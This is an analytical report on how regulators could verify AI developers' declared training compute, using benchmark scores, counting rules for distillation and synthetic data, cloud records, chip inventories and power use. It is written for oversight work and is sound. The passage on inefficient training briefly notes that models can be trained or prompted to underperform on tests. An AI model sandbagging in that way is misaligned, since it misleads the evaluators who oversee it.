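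### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was the better model, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) infers that OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute, though the exact totals are unknown.

OpenAI historically increased training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern. GPT-4.5 was an intermediate step. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect describing the work as "aiming for another 10x jump".

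Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic.

Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text, as for the later stages, known as post-training. New methods for training models to reason made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match the result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

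OpenAI applied the new methods to a model smaller than GPT-4.5, as far as its time and data allowed. It could have applied them to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long, because post-training a larger model requires more time and compute for experiments, as well as suitable data that OpenAI may not have had. Competitors were also gaining on OpenAI. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training runs. If we include experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5.

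A regulator using benchmark scores would have reached the opposite conclusion. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4.5's capability at 2.09 and GPT-5's at 2.65. With their average slope, the difference corresponds to

e^((2.65 − 2.09) / 0.168) ≈ 28

times as much compute for GPT-5. The slopes for the separate Llama generations give 16 to about 100 times. Correcting for the five months between the two releases reduces the 28 to about 13 at sixfold progress a year, and to about 5 even at 60-fold. So if OpenAI had truthfully declared that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, a check with k = 10 and the sixfold correction would have flagged the declaration as false.

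Epoch AI would not have made this mistake with its own method, because it does not estimate the compute of reasoning models from their scores. But this excludes most of the models a regulator would now care about. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

The method works better when the models are similar. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used the Llama 3 family to predict how much better GPT-4.5 should score than GPT-4 if OpenAI had given it ten times as much pre-training compute. The real scores matched or slightly beat the prediction. Neither GPT model had the new reasoning training, so extra pre-training could explain most of the gain.

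Even for this pair, correcting for release date can make the estimate worse. GPT-4's capability is 1.60, so the difference from GPT-4.5 corresponds to about 18 times as much compute, roughly twice the tenfold increase OpenAI was aiming for. But the releases were almost two years apart, and sixfold progress a year would account for a factor of 33 by itself. After the correction, GPT-4.5 appears to have used about half as much compute as GPT-4. The same correction is therefore too small for GPT-5 and far too large for GPT-4.5.

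### Who gets flagged

These errors don't affect all developers equally. The most efficient ones get better scores than their compute would suggest, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-V2, so a regulator would overestimate their compute and might accuse them of understating it. Erben and colleagues recommend investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. That would catch some dishonest developers, but it would also lead the regulator to investigate the most skilful ones. A developer that reports a quarter of its true compute can get the same scores as an honest one that reports the same amount but trains four times as efficiently, so the regulator would need evidence other than scores to tell them apart.

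Inefficient training has the opposite effect. A developer that needs five times the usual compute to reach a given score could declare a fifth of its true total, and its model would fall on the trend. A regulator would have little reason to suspect a mediocre model, even though its developer might have used more compute than the leading laboratories. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used compute on that scale, according to Epoch AI, but did not clearly outperform competitors' best models. Developers can also deliberately train or prompt a model to underperform on tests.

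### Spot checks of small declarations

Erben and colleagues nevertheless suggest that regulators could use scores to spot-check models whose declared compute is clearly below the threshold. Regulators would not need any sensitive technical information, and they could check a model before asking the developer anything. Erben and colleagues say this would work in theory, and the Commission has not adopted it as policy.

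Spot checks suit the method because a model declared far below the threshold can exceed it only if the developer greatly understated its compute. Suppose a model's true compute is exactly 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how often a check that flags 5% of honest declarations would also flag various false ones.

| Declared compute (FLOP) | Understatement | Flagged with a new curve (k = 5) | Flagged with a one-year-old curve (k = 9) |
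|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | 2x | 17% | 13% |
| 10^24 | 10x | 76% | 53% |
| 5 × 10^23 | 20x | 92% | 73% |
| 10^23 | 100x | more than 99% | 96% |

A developer that only wanted to avoid the European duties could declare just under the threshold of 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^24, and face a much lower risk of detection. But spot checks would limit how much developers could understate their compute. A developer that used 10^26 FLOP would have to understate it at least tenfold to get below the threshold, and a check with a new curve would flag that about three-quarters of the time.

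The regulator would have to run the benchmarks itself to achieve these rates. Scores depend on the prompt, any software tools available to the model and how long it may reason before answering, and developers choose settings that suit their own models. Erben and colleagues note that running benchmarks takes computation, time and expertise, but costs far less than repeating any part of a large training run.

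The regulator would also have to compare models with similar post-training. Smaller models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B now use reasoning methods too, so this applies even when a developer declares little compute. If the developer handed over a copy of the model saved before reasoning training began, the regulator could compare it with similar copies of other models. That would give a better estimate of pre-training compute, but the check would depend on the developer's cooperation and on the copy being genuine.

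## How much training compute leaves no trace in the finished model?

An inspector who knew a model's exact size and token count might still not know how much training compute the law counts. Developers also use compute to write training data, to run larger models for a smaller one to imitate, and to generate practice answers that they may throw away. Some of this compute counts towards the legal thresholds, but the formula 6 × P × D leaves it out, and the finished weights contain no record of how much was used.

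### What the rules count

The AI Act's 10^25 threshold applies to cumulative compute. According to Recital 111, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, this includes compute used for activities meant to make a model more capable before release. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material written by an AI model. The European Commission's guidelines give a general rule that a provider should count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

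That covers every operation that goes directly into updating the model's weights, and the generation of synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including samples the provider rejected. If a provider generated 100 answers and trained on the best ten, it has to count all 100. A provider that merges several models, or starts from an existing model's weights, must add the compute used to train those weights.

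The Commission lets providers leave out:

- generating synthetic data that anyone can access, because it may be impossible to tell from other public data
- evaluations and safety tests that don't improve the model
- exploratory experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something, and failed attempts at generating data
- training a "teacher" model for the new model to imitate, or a "reward" model to score its answers
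- repeating calculations to save memory.

To save memory, a developer can discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. This adds at most one more forward pass, or two operations per weight per token on top of the usual six. The chips then perform up to 33% more operations than the provider has to declare, slightly more than the Commission's 30% margin.

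For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission counts only the operations that go directly into updating the weights, so the same model can have two correct totals for training compute.

Erben and colleagues propose a narrower rule for cumulative compute, counting an operation only if it directly updates the final model's weights or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. They would therefore exclude compute used to generate synthetic data that another developer could reuse, whether or not the data is public. They argue that a developer who generates a dataset and one who acquires it elsewhere should have the same total. They also point out that it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model generated it. But they acknowledge that recital 111 explicitly mentions synthetic data generation, so their rule is hard to reconcile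 with the Act.

Counting rules also differ on inherited weights. Suppose a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten separately trained models, each of which took 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's rule, the total is at least 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest model's compute, which here is 10^25 FLOP, because combining models doesn't necessarily create new capabilities. They concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

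California's definition is shorter. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models. Because the definition lists only what the total must "include", a regulator could argue that other compute counts too, but a developer could reasonably leave it out.

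### A small model with a large teacher

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger teacher. The teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the developer trains the student to match these probabilities. These "soft labels" contain more information than the one token that actually came next. An essay by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

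Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. One of the students, Llama 4 Maverick, has 17 billion active parameters and 22 trillion training tokens, so its own training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The figures usually quoted for Behemoth are 288 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens. Meta didn't release Behemoth with the smaller models, so outsiders couldn't check its size, and the teacher's total is best treated as illustrative:

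6 × (2.88 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 23 times the student's total. Neither the Commission nor Erben and colleagues would add it to the student's compute.

Running the teacher to produce soft labels also takes compute. This needs only a forward pass, at two operations per weight per token. For all 22 trillion of the student's tokens, it comes to

2 × (2.88 × 10^11) × (2.2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

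This is more than five times the compute used to train the student and would exceed the European threshold by itself. Erben and colleagues would count it. The Commission excludes compute used to train a teacher but doesn't mention compute used to run one, so under its general rule the soft labels should probably count. Counting them would bring Maverick's total to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

However, Epoch AI notes that Maverick was "codistilled", which means that Meta trained teacher and student together. The forward passes that Behemoth, the teacher, needed for its own training could also supply soft labels for Maverick. Meta could argue that those passes belong to the teacher's training, which the Commission excludes. Maverick's total would then stay at 2.2 × 10^24. Both readings are defensible, but their totals differ by a factor of 6.6 and fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

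Suppose Meta had used a model like Behemoth to write 5 trillion of the student's training tokens, instead of producing soft labels. Generating text also takes about two operations per active weight per token, so this would have taken 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the student's own training. If Meta had kept only one token in ten, it would have had to generate 50 trillion tokens, which would have taken 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows which of these amounts of compute each rule would count.

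| Use of compute | Amount (FLOP) | European Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues' rule | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 2.2 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 5.2 × 10^25 | No | No | Not mentioned |
| Soft labels for 22 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^25 | Probably, unless part of the teacher's training | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Writing 5 trillion tokens that the developer uses | 2.9 × 10^24 | Yes, unless public | No | Not mentioned |
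| Writing 45 trillion tokens that the developer discards | 2.6 × 10^25 | Yes, unless the data is public | No | Not mentioned |

With the discarded text, the student's total would be 3.1 × 10^25 under the Commission's rule and 2.2 × 10^24 under the narrower one. The Commission's exception for public data also seems to let developers lower their totals. By publishing the dataset, Meta could arguably have excluded the compute used to generate it, although the model would be the same.

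A developer that buys synthetic data through another company's API has to count the compute used to generate that data, but it may not know how large the other company's model is.

An inspector could use the weights to estimate only the first row of the table. Some of the rest might show up in benchmark scores, since a good teacher or good synthetic data makes the student more capable, but the inspector couldn't tell that gain from the effect of efficient training.

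### Practice answers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is now a common way to improve a model's reasoning. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program or a reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This training doesn't change the number of parameters, and a developer's published token count may cover only pre-training.

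The share of compute that goes into writing the attempts depends on how many of them the developer trains on. Writing a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it. If the developer trains once on everything the model writes, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. The share rises to half if the model writes three tokens for each one used in training, and to 77% if it writes ten. Scoring the attempts with a large reward model would add more operations.

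AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues report that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 FLOP to train on it, a ratio of 540 to one. The program searched through many possible continuations before choosing a move. A language model that writes each answer straight through does no such search, so its ratio should be far lower.

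Under any of the three rules, a regulator could reasonably expect a developer to count the compute used to generate reinforcement learning attempts. SB 53 names reinforcement learning, Erben and colleagues include the attempts because they depend on the model's current state, and the Commission's general rule covers them. A developer that left this compute out would therefore be underreporting its total by whatever share the attempts make up.

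According to Epoch AI, post-training took no more than about a tenth of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Some stages took far less. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of preference training for Tülu 405B, a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, took 5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the original model.

Reasoning training uses more compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably needed less than 10% as much compute to turn GPT-4o into o1, its first reasoning model, as it had used to pre-train GPT-4o. This is a rough guess, since OpenAI hasn't confirmed that o1 was based on GPT-4o.

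The evidence is better for DeepSeek, which has published more about its methods. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model, or a sixth of the total. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training used about 20% of the total compute for R1, a related model. By these estimates, an inspector who applied the simple formula to pre-training alone would have to multiply the result by 1.2 to 1.25 to get the total.

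Reasoning training's share of compute has probably risen since these estimates were made in 2025. Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At that rate, a developer whose reasoning training used 10% as much compute as pre-training would be using equal amounts within about half a year. Growth would then have to slow, because reasoning training would be competing with the developer's other work for the same chips. The simple formula misses half the total if the two stages now use equal amounts, and three-quarters if reasoning training uses three times as much as pre-training.

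### Can better rules solve the problem?

Epoch AI and its co-writers argue that these changes make compute a steadily worse guide to which models are the most capable, in part because existing rules overlook distillation, synthetic data and reward models. They estimate that generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as its pre-training, though they call this a relatively extreme case. They also mention Kimi K2, for which Moonshot used models to create whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. It isn't clear how a provider should count the compute used for work like that.

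They also argue that an operation can improve a model far more in one stage of training than in another. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark, and o1 scored 77%, apparently after a small amount of extra training. The same compute used for further pre-training would have changed the score very little. Like Hooker, they add that training compute doesn't measure what a model gains from extra computation while answering, and they say the same about gains from software tools.

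Legislators could rewrite the rules to count more compute. The EU has partly done so, since the Act already names synthetic data. The Commission says its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. According to the text in AGORA, it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

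This answers the complaint about overlooked compute well, but it answers the other complaints less well, because counting more kinds of compute still treats every operation as equally useful and ignores tools. A regulator could give reasoning training extra weight, but nobody knows how much, and the right amount would depend on the quality of the pre-trained model.

The declared figure also becomes harder to verify as legislators require it to include more kinds of compute. An inspector with the weights can at least estimate the compute used to update them, but checking anything else requires the developer's records or hardware records. A figure that covered only weight updates would be the easiest to check, but it would put Maverick at 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP and leave out its teacher model, which took 23 times as much compute.

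Epoch AI and its co-writers would keep compute thresholds because they expect the most capable models to still come from the developers who spend the most on compute. They suggest combining compute with tests of what a model can do, or regulating particular uses of AI or whole companies instead of models. Regulating companies would avoid many of the disputes over which model an operation belongs to.

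### Can an inspector identify a parent or a teacher?

A developer that builds on an older model but declares only the training it did afterwards understates its compute under the Commission's rule. An inspector who has both sets of weights could detect this by comparing them. Models that start from different random weights end up with largely unrelated ones, even if they have the same design, whereas a model that continues from another's weights starts out identical to it and moves away gradually. A close match is therefore hard to explain by chance.

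For example, if Moonshot had declared only the extra training that turned Kimi K2 into K2.5, comparing K2.5 with K2's public weights should have revealed that it was built from K2. K2's published total of 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP would then have been the minimum training compute that K2.5 inherited.

The method needs the parent's weights, so it can't identify a parent that the developer has kept private. A developer could also disguise the connection by reordering the model's internal units, which rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers. An inspector would then have to look for the best alignment between the two models' units before comparing their weights. Changing the model's size or training it for much longer would make the match harder to find.

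Finding a teacher is harder, because the student can start from its own random weights and have a different design. The inspector has to rely on similarities in behaviour, such as unusual phrases or the shared wrong answers that Li found between endpoints with the same weights. A student might share some of its teacher's mistakes, but a model could also pick them up from public text that the teacher generated.

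Even proof that a teacher existed wouldn't show how much compute to add. In the Maverick example, soft labels for one trillion tokens would add 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and labels for all 22 trillion would add 22 times as much. The student would cross the European threshold with soft labels for about 13.5 trillion tokens, and a lineage test can't show whether the developer used more or fewer than that.

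### How large can an honest disagreement be?

Two people could honestly calculate very different totals from the same complete logs. The table compares the lower and higher totals in the cases above.

| Point of disagreement | Lower total (FLOP) | Higher total (FLOP) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data on the scale of phi-4's | – | – | 1.25 |
| Repeating the forward pass to save memory | – | – | 1.33 |
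| Soft labels for a student like Maverick | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 6.6 |
| A model built from ten others | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10 |
| Keeping 5 trillion of 50 trillion generated tokens | 2.2 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 14 |

The last two cases are hypothetical. The Commission's guidelines are fairly clear on both, but they aren't binding, and a developer could cite Erben and colleagues to support the lower figure. For a model with an ordinary training process, the choice of definition probably changes the total by less than a factor of 1.5. For a model that learned from a much larger one, it could realistically change the total by a factor of about 7, and possibly by 14 if the developer discarded most of the generated text.

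A factor of 7 is more than the 5.3-fold understatement that a check with k = 3 can detect. A more precise check wouldn't help, because the two sides disagree about what to count. Estimates of size and token count would support the developer's lower figure, but benchmark scores might suggest a higher one.

Before treating a gap as evidence of dishonesty, a regulator could ask for separate figures for weight updates, synthetic data, soft labels and inherited weights. A developer that had honestly read the guidelines as excluding soft labels could explain this and supply the missing figure. But if a developer had declared too few training tokens, its figure for weight updates would still be false under any definition of training compute.

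## What do billing, chip inventories and power use add?

A developer can misstate its token count without changing anything an inspector can see in the finished model. The machines are harder to hide, because cloud companies bill for them, manufacturers know who bought them, and a large training run can use as much electricity in a month as a small town. To compare these records with a declaration, a regulator has to convert the thresholds into chips, hours, money and energy.

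### The thresholds in physical units

At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs

(9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour

The European threshold therefore corresponds to

10^25 / (1.42 × 10^18) ≈ 7.0 million chip-hours

With its share of the server and the cooling, an H100 draws about 1.4 kW, so the run uses

7.0 million hours × 1.4 kW ≈ 9.8 million kWh, or 9.8 GWh

Newer chips need fewer hours and less energy for the same computation. Nvidia's B200, which followed the H100, can perform up to about 2,250 trillion operations a second and draws about 2 kW, including its share of the power used by the server and cooling.

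| | 10^25 FLOP, H100 | 10^26 FLOP, H100 | 10^25 FLOP, B200 | 10^26 FLOP, B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours (million) | 7.0 | 70 | 3.1 | 31 |
| Days on 10,000 chips | 29 | 290 | 13 | 130 |
| Electricity (GWh) | 9.8 | 98 | 6.2 | 62 |

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that renting an H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At those prices, 7.0 million chip-hours cost $11 million to $21 million. Heim and Koessler's figure of $7 million for the same threshold implies a price of about $1 an hour.

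Published conversions sometimes differ. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) say that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the peak speed used here, it would take about 38,000. Heim and colleagues may have assumed a slower version of the chip.

### How large are the errors?

An outsider has to guess the utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that a training run achieves. If it lies between 20% and 60%, 7 million H100-hours could represent 5 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a threefold range. An estimate that assumes about 35%, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, is wrong by at most a factor of √3. If the range covers 90% of runs, k is about 1.7 and the detectable understatement is 2.3-fold.

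Denain and Wu use a lower range for pre-training on H800s, with an 80% chance that utilisation is between 15% and 35%. This gives almost the same k, but the middle of their range is 23% instead of 35%. A regulator that used the wrong range would be off by a factor of 1.5, in addition to any other error.

Other records add errors of their own:

- If the regulator knows only how much the developer paid, it also has to guess the price per hour. With Denain and Wu's price range, k rises to 2.0.
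- If it knows the electricity used and the type of chip, it has to guess how much power each chip drew. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply about 1 kW per H100, compared with the 1.4 kW used here. Allowing 25% either way gives k = 1.8.
- If it doesn't know the type of chip, the error is larger. An A100, the generation before the H100, would use about 20 GWh to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than three times as much as a B200. That raises k to 2.3.
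- If the developer's cloud provider measures how busy the chips were, the regulator no longer has to guess the utilisation. The chips may still have repeated some calculations to save memory, which adds up to a third to the count. A k of 1.3 seems reasonable.

| Record | Error factor k | Detectable understatement |
|---|---|---|
| Measured chip activity | 1.3 | 1.5x |
| Chip-hours | 1.7 | 2.3x |
| Electricity, chip type known | 1.8 | 2.4x |
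| Amount paid | 2.0 | 2.9x |
| Electricity, chip type unknown | 2.3 | 3.5x |

All of these are better than benchmark scores, for which k is at least 5, or API tests, for which k is 7 to 9. But they measure the total computation that a set of chips performed, which may have gone into many models or none.

The figures are also based on the assumption that the chips spent their time on ordinary pre-training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the kind of work. Reinforcement learning is towards the low end because the model spends much of its time writing answers. Denain and Wu give 5% to 20% for it in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in the appendix. A regulator that assumed 35% for reinforcement learning could overestimate its compute by a factor of about 2 to 35.

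### What cloud companies already record

Many AI developers rent their chips. OpenAI owned hardly any in 2024, so its cloud spending covered essentially all the compute it used that year, according to Epoch AI. The cloud company has an independent record of every chip-hour such a developer uses.

Heim and colleagues looked at what these companies record, using privacy policies, other public information and interviews.

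| Type of data | Examples | Do cloud companies have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, IP addresses | Yes | Often |
| Billing data | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster data | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Server data | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
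| Contents of the work | Code, training data, settings | No, by design | – |

Billing data alone can identify customers who might have trained a large model. A customer that rented 10,000 H100s with fast connections between them for a month had enough computing power to reach 10^25 FLOP. Few customers rent on that scale, so a regulator would have a short list to investigate.

Data on the cluster and its servers can help show whether the customer trained a model. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to use thousands of chips that work at a fairly constant rate for weeks, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the outside internet. In a service that answers users' questions, traffic instead rises and falls with demand, and much of it goes to and from the internet.

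Software can recognise some of these patterns. Heim and colleagues cite a study in which a classifier trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs was 95% accurate at telling AI workloads apart. They doubt it would do as well in a commercial data centre. In such studies, researchers ran most of the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, and none tried to disguise them. A 5% error rate might also be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

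A customer's total compute use is only an upper limit on the compute used in any single training run. A customer that used 7 million H100-hours might have trained one model at the European threshold, trained ten models at a tenth of it, or only served an existing model. Measuring chip activity gives a more accurate total, but Heim and colleagues note that it is still an upper limit, because some operations may not have contributed to the model.

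A developer can also divide its work among several cloud companies. Suppose it trains a model for a month with one company, copies the weights to a second for another month and finishes with a third. If training took 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, each company would see only about 7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend recording the rate of computation as well as the total. All three companies would see a customer running several thousand chips at once, and a regulator that received all three records could add them up. The regulator would need to know that the accounts belonged to the same developer, which is a reason to identify customers.

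Some developers, such as Google and Meta, run their own data centres, so their usage records come from the company the regulator is checking. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to internal use. That would produce records in a standard format, but it wouldn't make them independent.

Erben and colleagues also report that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or cooperate with other governments, such as that of the United States, to get their cloud records. They suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud company for records to support their declarations. Honest developers would have an incentive to take part, but a dishonest one could decline or submit records from only one of the companies it used.

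### Which model did the computation go into?

Suppose a developer rents chips to train a model like Llama 3.1 405B and declares a quarter of the compute it used. The cloud company's records show 30.84 million H100-hours, the figure Meta reported for the real model. At 35% utilisation, that is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the declared figure. With k = 1.7, the check would flag the developer about 99% of the time if all the hours went into this model.

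The developer could reply that only a quarter of them did, and that the rest went into experiments and other models. This would be quite believable. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research and development computing with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
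|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A developer that said its final run used a quarter of its chip-hours would be claiming a larger share than any of these companies.

A regulator could multiply the company's total compute by the typical share used for final training runs, much as an inspector with the weights might assume a typical number of training tokens. The geometric mean of the three companies' shares is 14%. Their scatter gives k = 2.1, or 4.4 after allowing for the small sample. Including the error in converting chip-hours to operations raises k to about 5, so the smallest detectable understatement is 11-fold. This method therefore no longer has an advantage over benchmark scores. It also estimates compute for all the company's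 final runs together, so the regulator would still have to divide that total among them to check one model.

The shares are also rough. MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, and the largest of those may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. The shares measure spending, and experiments often leave chips idle, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

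MiniMax's accounts show that total spending can be a misleading guide to the compute used for any one model. At the middle of Denain and Wu's ranges for price and utilisation, $141 million buys about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the European threshold. But by the same conversion, the final runs together took only about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, spread over several models, so the total doesn't show whether any single model crossed the threshold. The estimate for the largest Hailuo model doesn't settle this either, since it runs from about 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

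Larger companies are even harder to check from their total spending. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost 0.02% to 0.04% of that. OpenAI could train hundreds of models at this threshold without its total bill looking unusual.

Cluster records can narrow this down by showing individual jobs. At 16,000 chips, a run like Llama 3.1 405B's would take about 80 days, and few experiments are that large. If the records show a single job of this size, the regulator can apply k = 1.7 to that job instead of the developer's total. The regulator still has to establish which model the job produced, because developers also train models they never release. A dishonest developer could attribute the job to one of those models and declare a smaller job for the model on sale.

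Employees may know which job produced which model. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, and that whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Another possibility is confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip can confirm facts about a job without revealing the code or data. Some current chips, including the H100, have this feature, but Heim and colleagues say nobody has fully tested this use in commercial conditions.

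### Making the total add up

A regulator can also ask a developer to account for all its computation, instead of trying to pick out one run. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. The regulator counts the chip-hours, works out how many the declared jobs should have taken and looks at what remains:

hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Suppose the H100s in a developer's data centre have been busy for 20 million chip-hours, and the developer declares one model trained with 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, training that model would take 7 million chip-hours. The other 13 million would be enough for another 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer would have to show how it used them by declaring its experiments, its other models and the queries it served to customers.

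This stops a developer from dismissing most of its chip-hours as "experiments" without evidence. But the regulator has to check the other jobs too, or the developer could invent some to account for the remaining chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating selected parts of declared jobs on computers that both sides trust. That would take far more work than examining one model, and it would expose research unrelated to the declaration.

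If the regulator assumes too low a utilisation, an efficient developer can complete its declared jobs in fewer hours than expected and use the spare time in secret. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming high efficiency to prevent this. But at an assumed 60%, the same model would account for only 4.7 million hours, and an honest developer whose chips ran at 40% would have 2.3 million hours that it couldn't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest that the regulator could help such developers become more efficient, though this would be difficult for a regulator to do.

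Compute accounting covers computation that leaves no trace in the weights. Generating synthetic data or soft labels uses chip time and electricity, so it appears in the total. However, running a model to write training data is much like running it to answer customers, and usage records may not distinguish the two. A developer could therefore report synthetic data generation as ordinary customer traffic.

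### Counting the chips

A chip inventory shows how much computation a developer could have done. Even at 60% utilisation, a developer needs about 530 H100s to reach 10^25 FLOP in a year and about 5,300 to reach 10^26. If it had fewer and rented none, the inventory would support its claim to be below the corresponding threshold.

For large developers, the ceiling set by chip inventory is too high to be useful. Erben and colleagues mention Meta's announced acquisition of 350,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 4.4 × 10^27 operations in a year, about 115 times the total used to train Llama 3.1 405B, so any figure Meta might declare for a single model would fall below the ceiling.

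Ownership doesn't show who used the chips, either. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX has rented data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Its records of the largest sites list SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre but Anthropic as the user. A regulator that relied on ownership would attribute Anthropic's work there to a competitor.

Cloud companies could close part of this gap by checking who their large customers are, as banks do. Heim and colleagues think this is feasible because few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model. A customer could still hide behind another company, so they suggest the more thorough checks that banks use for risky clients, which identify the people who ultimately own or control a business.

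A register of large clusters would also help if its size limit were low enough. President Biden's executive order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s. A cluster of that size can reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in three days at 40% utilisation. A cluster half that size would have been exempt but could reach the threshold in six days. The limit would have to be about 3,250 H100s to cover every cluster that could cross the threshold within 90 days.

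Sales records can reveal owners who don't register. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If these were all H100s, they could perform more than a thousand training runs of 10^25 FLOP in a year.

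Tracing a chip to its owner is easier than finding the building it is in. Epoch AI had located facilities containing just 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

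This matters more for the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP than for the American threshold of 10^26. A thousand H100s would take about ten months to reach 10^25, so a site too small to stand out in satellite images could do it within a year. The same site would need eight years to reach 10^26. A developer could reach it sooner by linking several small sites, although coordinating them would be difficult.

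*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for data centres, partly because of this possibility. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so a register could follow each one from the factory. Inspectors could then visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. The paper is about agreements between governments that distrust each other. For a regulator checking one company's declaration, a count of its chips would usually be enough, though even a perfect count would give only an upper limit on the company's training compute.

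### Reading the meter

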